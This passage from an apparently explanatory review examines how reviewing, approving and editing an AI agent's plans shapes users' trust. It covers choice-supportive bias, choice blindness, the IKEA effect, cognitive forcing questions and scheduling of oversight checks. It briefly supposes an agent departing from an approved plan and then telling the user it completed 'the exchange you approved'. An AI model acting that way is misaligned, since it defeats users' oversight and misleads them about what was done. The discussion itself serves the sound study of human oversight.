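The size of the illusion depends on how often the user notices flaws, how often she repairs them correctly, and how often the agent follows her repairs. If she notices half of all flaws and correctly repairs 80% of those, and the agent follows 90% of her repairs, her editing will fix 36% of flawed plans (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). But if she thinks she notices 80% of flaws and that the agent always follows the plan, she will expect to fix 64% (0.8 × 0.8 × 1). The difference of 28 percentage points is an illusion of control, and it would exist even if she had never edited a plan.

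Her mistake may come from imperfect information rather than bias. Collins (2016) argues in *The illusion of the illusion of control* that imperfect information may better explain many such findings. Most buttons do something, so it is reasonable to press the one in the lift. A user who asks for the best exchange rate in the currency plan can also reasonably expect the agent to look for one, unless she knows that its purchase command cannot include such a request. Lack of information can also make people underestimate their control, for instance if they think splitting a step only tidies up the plan.

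Approval gives even less control when the agent departs from the plan. A user may read every step carefully and correct the only flaw, but her corrections matter only if the agent follows them. When an AI ignores an edited assumption, as seemed to happen in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment, the edit has no effect, and a user who doesn't check the result has no way of knowing.

To deal with departures, users need to notice them while they can still intervene. In the currency task, users cannot add a step once execution has begun, so even a user who spots the problem then has no control over it.

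## Does approving a plan make people favour it afterwards?

A user's opinion of a plan can change after she approves it. Choice-supportive bias could make her remember the plan as better than it was, like it more than she did before, or feel surer that it will work. Psychologists have studied these effects separately, mostly by having people choose between options. An agent usually offers a single plan, so it's uncertain how much of this evidence applies to approval.

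### Remembering the chosen option too kindly

In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2000), students chose between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates. Each person had good and bad features, such as "quite intelligent" and "easily discouraged". After 5 to 45 minutes of unrelated questionnaires, the students saw these features again, mixed with new ones, and said which person each feature had belonged to or that it was new.

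In every version, their answers favoured the person they had chosen, by between 0.22 and 0.44 standard deviations. The effect was largest among 172 students choosing a roommate. These students wrongly recognised 54% of the new positive features but only 15% of the new negative ones, and they tended to attribute the positive ones to the roommate they had chosen.

These results don't prove that choosing distorted anyone's memory. A student who liked one roommate from the start would probably choose that person, and would probably credit them with good qualities later even without being asked to choose. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, got around this problem by falsely reminding some participants that they had picked an option they had actually rejected. Those participants' memories then favoured that option, so believing that you chose something seems to be enough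 to make your memory favour it.

The bias was weaker for negative features, and in three of the five versions it was too small to detect. Students also remembered negative features better. When they recognised one, they attributed it to the right job candidate 95% of the time, compared with 82% for positive features.

If this carries over to agents, a user who notices a flaw and approves the plan anyway will probably remember the flaw. But she may also remember safeguards the plan never had, such as a step for comparing exchange rates. A user who missed the flaw can't have forgotten it, so biased memory can't explain why so many people initially trusted the currency plan. It could, however, affect how a user later works out what went wrong or decides whether to approve a similar plan.

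### Liking an option more after choosing it

*Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956) tested a prediction from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when the good points of an option clash with their decision to reject it, and they reduce the discomfort by thinking better of what they chose and worse of what they rejected.

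Brehm had 225 students rate eight products, including a toaster and a desk lamp, on an eight-point scale. Most then chose one of two products as payment, watched the experimenter pack it up, and rated everything again. When the first ratings of the two products were almost equal, the gap between them grew by 0.92 points in favour of the chosen one, mostly because the rejected product's rating fell by 0.66 points. When one product had first been rated well above the other, the gap grew by 0.62 points.

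Other students read about good and bad points of both products after choosing. For them, the gap grew by 0.79 points if the products had been almost equal and by only 0.11 if they hadn't. Another 30 students received a product without choosing it, and their rating of it did not change once Brehm corrected for the fact that ratings tended to drift even for products not on offer.

But Brehm left out 48 students who chose the product they had initially rated lower. Excluding such participants was common, but it later turned out to be a serious problem.

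### How ratings spread when nobody changes their mind

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that Brehm's method would find an effect even if choosing had none. Suppose 100 people rate two plans, A and B, and everyone gives both plans 5 out of 10. These first ratings are rough. Half of the people really think that A deserves a 6 and B a 4, and the other half think the opposite. They choose the plan they really prefer, then rate both again, this time accurately:

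| | First ratings | Choice | Second ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people who really prefer A | A 5, B 5 | A | A 6, B 4 |
| 50 people who really prefer B | A 5, B 5 | B | A 4, B 6 |
| Average of all 100 | A 5, B 5 | – | A 5, B 5 |

The chosen plan has risen by a point and the rejected plan has fallen by a point, although nobody's opinion has changed. Choosing only revealed which people had preferred which plan all along. (The second ratings needn't be perfect, as long as their errors average out.)

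The same thing happens whenever ratings and choices both reflect people's preferences but the ratings do so imperfectly. Let D be the gap between the first ratings of A and B. If preferences are stable and ratings are unbiased, the average gap in the second ratings is still D. But people who choose A tend to like it more, relative to B, than people who choose B do. Therefore:

average second gap among those who chose A > D > average second gap among those who chose B

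In both groups, the gap has moved in favour of the chosen option, so people seem to have grown fonder of what they chose. In the example, D is 0, and the second gap is 2 among those who chose A and −2 among those who chose B.

Leaving people out of the analysis creates the same illusion. If researchers drop the 50 people who chose B, plan A's rating appears to rise from 5 to 6 among the rest. In a control group that never chose, it stays at 5, because that group still includes people who would have chosen B. Brehm had checked the students he dropped and found that, if anything, they too had moved towards the product they chose. He found this reassuring, but the same result would follow from Chen and Risen's argument. The same selection problem makes people who approve a flawed plan look more confident than those who reject it.

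To measure the illusion, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Everyone also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, but half made this choice between the two rankings and half only after the second. A choice can't affect a ranking that someone has already made, so any change in the second group must have another cause. A further 100 students took part in a similar experiment in which they knew they would receive the print they chose. The table shows the average number of places the chosen print rose plus the number the rejected print fell:

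| | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, most of the apparent effect was present in people who had not yet chosen, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. In the second, about half of the effect was present before people chose. The remaining difference was borderline significant (p = 0.06), so choosing may have had some effect when people were certain to get what they picked.

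Later studies support a real effect. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs that avoid the illusion. On average, choosing changed preferences by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that publication bias explained the result. For scale, the difference of about 0.38 standard deviations in Chen and Risen's second experiment equalled one place in a ranking of 15 prints, adding together one print's rise and the other's fall.

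*Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), however, describes a large, preregistered online experiment that found no sign that merely choosing changes preferences. It tested decisions under risk, which are arguably more like approving an agent's plan than picking a poster is. Trust in a plan, unlike fondness for a poster, is a belief about what will happen and can be wrong, so someone could come to like a plan more without trusting it more.

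### Surer once the bet is placed

Studies of gambling measure something closer to trust. Knox and Inkster (1968) asked people at a racetrack about their horse's chances, some just before they placed a bet and others just after. According to Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*, as quoted on the website Daily Speculations, people were tentative thirty seconds before betting and significantly more optimistic thirty seconds after. Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, found the same pattern when they interviewed visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition just before or just after committing to play games of chance.

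Approving a plan resembles paying for a bet, because in both cases the person commits to something whose outcome is still unknown, and committing doesn't improve the odds. If approval had the same effect as betting, a user would trust the currency plan more just after clicking "approve" than just before.

But the people asked before betting were different from those asked after. Some of those asked before may have been about to switch horses or walk away, and anyone who walked away could not be asked after betting. The group asked afterwards would then contain fewer doubters, even if betting made no one more confident. The fair study also conflicts with the lottery experiments by Klusowski and colleagues, in which choosing did not make people more optimistic. It may matter that people at the fair had sought out the game and agreed to play it.

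Confidence may also grow before the commitment. The horse-care site Mad Barn summarises a 2004 experiment in which people rated horses' chances in a simulated race three times before betting and once afterwards. Their ratings of the horse they eventually chose rose before the bet as well as after it. By analogy, a user might talk herself into trusting a plan while deciding whether to approve it, in which case approving it would not have caused that trust. To detect this, researchers would need to measure trust as soon as people had read the plan, because a first measurement just before the click would miss the earlier rise.

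### Would users notice that the plan had changed?

People sometimes favour an option they never chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Three times in each session, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% including swaps they reported afterwards.

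The researchers call this choice blindness. People explained choices they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as choices they had made. Some cited features that only the swapped face had. Some answers could only apply to the face they had originally chosen, such as praising a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn, so some trace of the real choice survived.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with text written by AI. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI responses and chose the better one from each pair. In a fifth of cases, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining that people associated the planet Venus with the Devil, then praised the swapped-in answer, which called Lucifer a planet,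 as "specific and accurate".

Participants may not have cared much which response was better. Their choices matched existing ratings of the same pairs only 56% of the time, and guessing would match 50%. Wu notes that people detect more swaps, between a third and a half, in experiments about their moral views. 40% of Wu's participants showed some awareness of the swaps, though most of them missed the majority of swaps.

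Users might overlook a change to a plan they had approved, though this is an extrapolation from these experiments. For example, if an agent carried out only the purchase in the currency task, then reported that it had completed "the exchange you approved", the user might accept this and even explain why she wanted it done that way. Henkel and Mather's result suggests that she might also remember the altered plan favourably later, because she would believe it was her choice.

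Users may well do better than Wu's participants, who could not look back at their original choice, because an agent can keep the approved plan on screen. Users also have their own goals, and someone who needs 5,000 dollars sold has a reason to check that the sale happened. Researchers could test this by altering one step after people approve a plan, leaving the original plan visible to half of them, and asking them all why they approved the altered step.

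Choice blindness also provides evidence that the effect on preferences is real. Wu cites research in which people chose between two faces, were shown the rejected one as if they had picked it, and tended to choose that face later. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply here, because the participants had originally preferred the other face.

### One plan and one click

Most of these experiments offer at least two options, and much of the change in ratings comes from people rating the rejected option lower. When Brehm's participants chose between products they liked about equally, this accounted for over two-thirds of the change, at least among those who received no further information. A user who approves the only plan on offer has no rejected plan to rate lower. The students who received a product without choosing it did not come to like it more, and their situation is closer to that of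 a user whose agent starts work without asking.

Approval falls in between, since the user could have sent the plan back or done the task herself. If dissonance is the cause, the effect should be strongest in people who seriously considered those alternatives. Someone who almost did the currency exchange by hand has a decision to justify, so she might trust the agent's plan more after approving it. We'd expect little of this bias in people who press a key without reading, because they have hardly made a decision. Careless approval still leaves just as many flawed plans in place.

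This effect should be stronger when an agent offers several plans. The user would come to favour the plan she approved and think less of the others, mainly if the choice had been close. If the approved plan then ran into problems, she might be slow to return to one she had rejected. But alternative plans for the same task often share most of their steps, which could weaken the effect. In Brehm's experiment, 11 students happened to face a close choice between similar products, such as a toaster and a sandwich grill. Only 27% of them shifted towards the product they chose, compared with 59% of those choosing between dissimilar products. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance.

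Other studies with AI come close to testing this, but involve a different kind of choice. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing a recommendation presented as an AI's. They found the recommendation more trustworthy, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own diagnosis. This may be bias in favour of a judgement they had already committed to. It may also be partly reasonable, because two independent opinions that agree are more likely to be right.

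*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that AI support was better only among people who had chosen the AI. They may have chosen it because they already expected it to suit them. To rule out this explanation for plans, researchers could copy Chen and Risen's design. Everyone would rate two plans twice. Half would choose one of the plans before the second rating, and half would choose after it. With a single plan, researchers could have half the people decide whether to approve it before the second rating and half after it. If people who had already approved the plan trusted it no more than people who had yet to decide, approval would not be what made them favour it.

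## Does helping to write a plan make people overvalue it?

People tend to value things more when they have worked on them. This is called the IKEA effect, after the company whose furniture customers assemble at home. Editing a plan takes more work than approving it, so the effect might lead a user to trust a flawed plan because she helped to write it. There is good evidence of the effect for small objects that people put together themselves. It is much less clear that it extends to a plan that an agent wrote and a user changed in one or two places, or that valuing a plan more means trusting it more.

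### Boxes, origami and Lego

The name comes from *The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2011), which reports four experiments. In the first, 52 people at a university either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected a pre-assembled one, then bid for it with their own money. They got the box only if their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, so their best strategy was to bid what the box was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents. The boxes were all alike, so customization doesn't explain the builders' higher bids.

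In the second experiment, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid 23 cents for it, while people who hadn't folded any bid 5 cents for the same pieces. Non-folders bid 27 cents for origami by experienced folders, so the beginners valued their own work almost as highly as others valued an expert's.

A small follow-up comes closest to measuring whether people wrongly expect others to value their work as highly as they do. Fourteen students bid 19 cents on average for cranes they had folded, and guessed that a typical student would bid 21 cents. Outsiders had bid 5 cents in the main experiment, which suggests the guess was about four times too high. A user who made the same mistake about a plan they helped write would expect any sensible reader to approve it.

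In the third experiment, 118 students worked in pairs with small Lego sets, and each bid on their own set and their partner's:

| | Average bid on own set | Average bid on partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received the set already built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built the set | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built the set and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who had built a set and left it standing bid significantly more for their own. In the last experiment, 39 people worked on a storage box, and the researchers stopped some of them two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46, compared with $0.59 for those who had to stop. Norton and colleagues conclude that work adds value only when people complete it successfully. The box experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because an unfinished box is a worse product. Nobody bid on a box they hadn't worked on, so we can't tell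 whether people who stopped early still overvalued theirs.

It isn't obvious when a user's work on a plan is complete. She finishes editing before the agent starts, but the plan achieves nothing until the agent carries it out. If finishing the edit is enough to make her overvalue the plan, she might already do so when she decides whether to approve it. If the effect depends on a successful result, it would come too late to influence that decision. Some tools may also prevent the effect by accident. In one of the data analysis tools that Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested, changing an early step undid some of the user's work, a bit like having to take the Lego apart, because it discarded her edits to later steps.

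### Why work might add value

One possible cause is effort justification, in which people value something more because they worked hard for it. Norton and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation, and that people also enjoy feeling competent when they finish a task. The Lego results support this view, because students who built their set and then took it apart bid less than those who only built it, even though they had done more work and handled the pieces for longer.

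Another possible explanation is psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" whether or not it legally is. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) again found that people would pay more for products they had assembled, and provided evidence that this feeling is the reason.

These explanations lead to different predictions about plans. If effort is the cause, users should overvalue plans they struggled with, even if their edits achieved nothing. If competence is the cause, a long struggle could make users value the plan less, while a quick edit that seems to solve a problem could make them value it more. If ownership is the cause, a tiny change might be enough, as long as it makes the plan feel like the user's own.

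### Attached to a plan, but no surer of it

Someone can like a plan more without trusting it more. An investment portfolio tests this better than a paper crane does, because its worth depends on future events and not on who put it together.

In *MyPortfolio*, Brunner, Gamm and Mill (2022) tested whether people overvalue a portfolio they have built themselves. They designed the experiment to rule out customisation, actual ownership and learning as explanations. Building a portfolio made people significantly more attached to it, but they didn't value it more highly or trade it differently. This is only one experiment, but if plans work the same way, a user who edits one might grow attached to it and still judge its chances of success as an outsider would.

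### Is one changed line enough?

Norton and colleagues begin their paper with the story of instant cake mixes, which caught on in the 1950s after manufacturers changed the recipe so that cooks had to add an egg. The story suggests that a small contribution can be enough to make people value the result more, though the researchers note that sales probably changed for several reasons. Their own experiments don't settle whether a small contribution is enough, because builders normally assembled the whole object, and those who had to stop early both did less work and ended up with something unfinished. The researchers also suspect that the effect is weaker when several people contribute, because each feels less ownership. It might be weaker for the same reason when an agent writes nearly all of a plan.

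*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on small contributions to AI's work. Thirty people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of one written by AI, chose one of three written by AI, and received an AI-written one they could not change. They then rated who had controlled the content and who each text should belong to, on scales from "me" to "AI".

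Editing a postcard gave people a significantly stronger sense of control than choosing or simply receiving one. But they didn't feel significantly more ownership of the edited postcard than of the other AI postcards, and they felt much less ownership of all three than of the one they had written. Since the AI postcards were meant to be 100 to 200 words, people could change roughly 15% to 30% of the text, which is more than many users change in a plan. With only 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People who felt more in control tended to feel only slightly more ownership, with a 10-point difference in control corresponding to about a 2-point difference in ownership on a scale of the same length.

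Despite feeling little ownership, most participants put their own names on the AI postcards when they published them online. For each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 credited the AI. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. In a second study, 96 people published postcards that they believed an AI or a human ghostwriter had written for them. The form now listed the AI as a possible author, and 25 people still left it out. So a user who presents an agent's plan to her colleagues as her own may not feel that it is hers, let alone overvalue it.

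The kind of contribution may matter more than the amount. In two experiments with imagined purchases, *How a customer participates matters* found that customers saw more value in helping to design a product than in helping to produce it. A user might similarly feel more ownership of a budget after deciding what it should include than after fixing the format of its steps. If so, the edits that most increase her attachment may do less to make the plan work than a dull repair, such as splitting the faulty step in the currency plan.

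Recent research on creative work even suggests that people value what they make with AI less than what they make alone. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 250 British adults to recall one work they had created alone and one they had created with AI. On seven-point scales, participants rated the AI-assisted work lower for quality (4.92 against 5.38) and much lower for effort (3.86 against 5.39). They also felt it expressed less of who they were. Research that Carson and colleagues cite suggests that AI reduces experts' sense of ownership more than novices'.

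We can't tell from these ratings whether participants overvalued or undervalued their work, because no outsider judged it. Participants also recalled two different works, and they may have used AI for projects they cared less about. Most importantly, the ratings compared work made with AI to work done alone. A user could value a plan she co-edited less than one she wrote herself but more than the agent's untouched draft, and only the preference over the untouched draft would be an IKEA effect of editing.

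### Credit and blame when a co-edited plan fails

Taking part can also change whom people hold responsible for the result. Self-serving bias is the tendency to claim more than one's share of the credit for a joint success and less than one's share of the blame for a failure. Bendapudi and Leone (2003), in *Psychological Implications of Customer Participation in Co-Production*, tested whether customers show this bias when they produce something jointly with a company.

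In their first study, 124 students read six stories about a customer called Pat, who for example bought a bookshelf. Either the shop assembled it or Pat had to. The shelf then turned out sturdier than expected, less sturdy, or about as expected. In every version the assembly went fine, so Pat's work had no bearing on the outcome. Students rated how satisfied Pat would be with the company. A second study, with 135 students, used the same stories but gave Pat a choice about whether to take part. The table compares Pat's satisfaction with the company after taking part and after leaving the work to the company:

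| Outcome | Pat had no choice | Pat chose |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Lower after taking part (6 of 6 stories) | Lower after taking part (5 of 6) |
| Worse than expected | No significant difference (6 of 6) | Higher after taking part (4 of 6) |
| As expected | No significant difference (4 of 6) | No significant difference (4 of 6) |

Bendapudi and Leone infer that customers who take part keep some of the credit for a good outcome but accept blame for a bad one only if they chose to take part. The results fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because the study measured satisfaction rather than blame and the students were imagining someone else's reactions. *A light in the dark* (2017) reports more favourable results from two experiments, in which taking part reduced the self-serving bias.

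Most plan modes make editing optional, which resembles the second study. If users react as the students expected Pat to, those who edit a plan will give the agent too little credit when the task succeeds and partly blame themselves when it fails, even if their edit had nothing to do with the failure. Suppose a user rewords one hotel request in the Japan plan and the agent then picks the wrong route. If she thinks her edit caused the mistake, her trust in the agent will fall less than it should, and she may let it choose the route again.

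Users can also make the opposite mistake and blame the agent for a fault they introduced. Someone who deletes the step that cancels Thursday's morning alarm will still be woken at 7:30. If she edited the plan because she felt obliged to, she might blame the agent and keep making similar edits. To assign blame correctly, she needs to know which step caused the failure and who wrote it. A record of changes to the plan would help her identify the writer.

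Trust ratings in *Plan-Then-Execute* were similar with and without editing tools, so they don't show either pattern. But about half of the tasks succeeded, so too little credit for successes and too little blame for failures could have cancelled each other out.

### Comparing the editor with an outsider

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people with editing tools had less confidence in planning than people without them. This counts against a strong IKEA effect, but not decisively. Many found the planning hard, and Norton and colleagues argue that work adds no value if it doesn't feel successful. Participants also rated planning in general, not the particular plans they had changed.

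The origami experiment compared how makers and outsiders valued the same object, but these studies of agents lack that comparison. Experts rated the edited plans in the study by He and colleagues, but they knew how the agent turned steps into actions. An editor who trusts a plan that an expert rates poorly may have missed a flaw that any ordinary reader would miss, rather than overvalued her own work. Most people without editing tools seem to have missed such flaws too.

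Researchers could make a better comparison by giving each edited plan to a second user with the same training, the same request and as much time to study the plan. Both users would estimate the chance that the plan will work, and the researchers would then run it. Suppose 60% of the edited plans succeed, while the editors estimate 80% on average and the second users 75%. The editors are overconfident by 20 percentage points and the second users by 15, so editing can explain at most 5 points of the editors' overconfidence.

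Even those 5 points might not be an IKEA effect. People make the changes they believe in, so an editor will usually agree with her own edit more than a stranger does, however little work it took. Norton and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same box to assemble with the same instructions. Researchers could tell one group exactly which changes to make, and have another group watch the software make identical changes. Some changes should improve the plan and others should make it worse, without participants being told which. If the people who typed the changes are more confident that the worsened plans will work, then typing the changes has inflated their trust.

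The assigned changes could range from a single line to most of the plan, which would show how much work people must put into a plan before they overvalue it. Participants should also say how much the plan feels like their own and how much they would bet on it, since the portfolio experiment suggests that the two do not always rise together. An easier first step would be to show new readers the plans that participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* edited, and ask them the same yes/no question about trust.

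## What makes a review correct trust?

A review corrects trust only if it lowers trust in flawed plans more than in sound ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of the sound plans and about 87% of the flawed ones. If a warning that AI makes mistakes had cut both rates to 67%, people would have trusted fewer flawed plans but also fewer sound ones, and their average calibration score would have stayed at 0.50.

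The most promising remedy so far is to ask users to identify a plan's assumptions before they can continue. The evidence comes mainly from one experiment, and its published analyses contradict each other. Showing people how earlier plans turned out may also help. Extra checks during execution save time if the agent goes wrong early, but it isn't known whether they make trust more accurate.

### Questions that users can't skip

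A cognitive forcing question is meant to prompt deliberate checking by requiring the user to answer it before going on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt routine judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that, in that study, forcing people to think reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

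In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh and colleagues tried the method on plans. The 214 participants each did five writing tasks, in which an AI system presented a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted error. The plan for a report on an app's user reviews included a step to emphasise the positives, although many reviews were complaints. The plan for reorganising council minutes lacked a step, and the plan for summarising a news article had irrelevant steps.

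Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were to use, from 1 to 5. They then went through one of four procedures, rated readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI:

| Group | What people did between the two ratings | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Clicked "Proceed" | 60 |
| Assumptions | Said what at least one step of the plan took for granted | 45 |
| What-if | Picked the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed | 50 |
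| Both | Answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question | 59 |

The researchers used the written feedback to measure overreliance (accepting work with a planted error) and underreliance (rejecting work without one). A good remedy should reduce overreliance more than it increases underreliance.

### Did naming assumptions help?

The assumptions group had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance, but the only statistically significant difference was that it overrelied less than the what-if group, by roughly 19 percentage points at most, judging from the published effect size. Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". With 45 people in one group and 60 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of ten percentage points.

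A second analysis accounted for differences between tasks and between people, such as how open-minded they were. In this analysis, the assumptions group, which had seemed the most accurate, had the lowest accuracy at 33%, compared with 42% for the group asked both questions, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people who named assumptions were less accurate than people who clicked a button.

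The researchers probably coded the outcome backwards in this analysis, which would make the percentages error rates. The four groups appear in exactly the reverse of their original order. The tasks are reversed too, since people were less accurate on flawed plans in the first analysis and more accurate on them in the second. A coding mistake would also explain the odd finding that open-minded people were less accurate.

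If this is right, the assumptions group was correct about 67% of the time and the control group 48%. The difference was significant in one test (p = 0.002) but not in another that corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.33). Someone would have to rerun the analysis to be sure.

### Did people become surer of flawed plans?

The control group could have provided evidence on whether going through a review makes people more confident. These 60 people rated each plan and draft, clicked "Proceed" and rated them again, without learning anything new in between. If the review itself inflated their trust, their ratings of flawed work should have risen.

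Ghosh and colleagues don't report whether this happened. They counted how often people changed their ratings but don't say whether the ratings went up or down. The control group changed its ratings least often and the assumptions group most often, but the gap was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for individual differences. Participants also rated their confidence in the plan and draft, but only after the procedure, and the paper gives no results for these ratings.

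The researchers could probably answer the question with their existing data by comparing the control group's average readiness ratings before and after the click, separately for flawed and sound plans. A rise for flawed plans would still not prove that approval inflates trust, because clicking "Proceed" only took people to the next question and didn't approve anything.

### Why asking about assumptions might work

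Ghosh and colleagues suggest that assumptions are easier to examine because they are built into the steps of the plan. To answer the what-if question well, people have to imagine a change and follow its effects through the remaining steps.

The two questions also direct attention differently. In the app review task, someone who considers what the step about positives assumes may realise that it depends on users being mostly happy, and go back to the reviews to check. Someone who looks for the most critical step may choose the one about sorting reviews into themes, and can explain what would happen if it failed without ever looking at the faulty step about positives.

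For the currency plan, the what-if question might lead a user to say that no money will change hands if step 2 fails, which is true but reveals no flaw. The assumptions question could lead her to say that step 2 assumes the agent can make two transactions in one step, which is the flaw. But she would have to remember how this agent works to realise that the assumption is false.

The assumptions question may have had an unfair advantage because it came with suggested answers. GPT-4o wrote possible assumptions for each step, and people could select from these or write their own. For the council minutes, one suggestion was that executives didn't need to focus on action items. The plan had no step for action items, so just reading this suggestion could have made people notice the gap. The what-if question used the same wording for every task and gave no hints. In real use, an agent that writes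 questions about its own plan might not hint at a flaw it has overlooked.

According to the paper's abstract, users found the what-if question more helpful, but the evidence is weak. Ratings of the two questions didn't differ significantly. People rated answering both as significantly more helpful than answering either one, although doing so didn't reduce overreliance any further. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried every procedure except answering both questions, six liked the assumptions question best and four the what-if question. One interviewee found the what-if question "more mental work than I expected". Overall workload in the main experiment was similar in all four groups, so the questions don't seem to have been a great burden.

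Participants also had the finished draft in front of them, so they weren't approving a plan before execution. Of the 12 people interviewed, five concentrated on the draft first and only four began with the plan. A reader can see from a one-sided draft that something went wrong, but a user approving the currency plan has no result to inspect yet. The questions may be less effective before execution because there is less to check the plan against, or more effective because the user has only the plan to look at.

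### When should an agent stop for a check?

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight strategies by how users delegate work and how engaged they are. Forcing questions are meant to make users more engaged. Changing when the agent stops for a check affects delegation because it determines how far the agent gets on its own.

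Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began *When Should Users Check?* by watching eight people use commercial agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. Six said that even though they could take over at any time during execution, they were unsure when to look.

The researchers then built a model that schedules checks so as to minimise the total time a task takes. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that n steps in a row all succeed is pⁿ, and the chance that the first mistake occurs at step m is:

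p^(m − 1) × (1 − p)

For each possible schedule, the model uses these probabilities to estimate how long it will take to check the work, find the first mistake and redo everything from there. One of the tasks was an online shopping order with eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of success. The chance of completing the order without a mistake was therefore 0.875⁸, or 34%.

Suppose the agent makes a mistake in step 2 of this order. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo steps 2 to 8, which takes 140 seconds at 20 seconds per step. If she also checks after step 4, it must redo only steps 2 to 4, which takes 60 seconds, so the extra check saves 80 seconds. If the mistake is in step 8, the extra check saves no repeated work, though it leaves her with fewer steps to search for the mistake.

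An experiment fits this reasoning. In it, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, and the model's schedule of checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%). The schedule reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the extra checks to a single check at the end. But six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, so extra checks would save less time with a more reliable agent.

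Zhou and colleagues didn't measure trust, so we can't tell from this experiment whether extra checks make it more accurate. Their model also assumes that users notice a mistake whenever they check, but when the researchers watched people use real agents, participants failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials.

The method could still help users who trust an agent too much, because it decides how often to check from the agent's record and not from the user's impression. Participants expected the shopping task to need few checks because it seemed easy, but agents often got it wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimated reliability of each step as follows, where α counts successes and β counts failures:

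estimated reliability = α / (α + β)

If the counts start at 9 successes and 1 failure, perhaps based on published tests, the estimate is 90%. If the agent then fails in 4 of its next 10 attempts, the estimate falls to 15/20, or 75%, and the system will schedule more checks. But if the user notices only two of the four failures, and the system counts the others as successes, the estimate will be 17/20, or 85%. The system will then schedule too few checks for users who miss failures, who are the ones who most need help.

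### Learning from results and predicting them

People might also judge plans better if they learned which earlier ones had worked. In the robot experiment, participants trusted the search program more than the less reliable GPT-4o, and the gap grew from 1.7 to 2.4 points after they learned whether the plans were correct. This suggests that feedback can bring trust closer to reliability, but the result concerns trust in the planners rather than in particular plans.

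Feedback can also make people better at checking without making their confidence more accurate. This seemed to happen with the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, though practice may also have improved their checking.

In everyday use, people get feedback only on the plans they allow to run. The user in the earlier example passes 78 plans out of 100, 15 of them flawed. She can find out about those 15, but she never learns that seven of the 22 plans she rejected would have worked. This feedback could teach her to be more careful, but not that she is sometimes too suspicious. An agent could give her more balanced feedback by trying out some rejected plans on a copy of her data.

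Feedback on approved plans corrects trust only if users notice failures. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, about half of the participants who couldn't change anything trusted the execution of the currency task, although it failed every time.

Another possible remedy is to have users write down the steps they expect before they see the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before reaching their own, an effect called anchoring. A user who has already listed the steps has something independent to compare with the agent's plan.

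However, if she writes down that the currency plan should include a purchase and a sale, she will find both and feel reassured. If she instead writes down how her euro and dollar balances should change, she is more likely to notice afterwards that the sale is missing. Her prediction may also be wrong, and she could then reject a sound plan or trust a flawed one that makes the same mistake. Researchers could test this by having half of a group write their expectations before seeing a plan and the other half afterwards, using both sound and flawed plans.

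### What experienced users do

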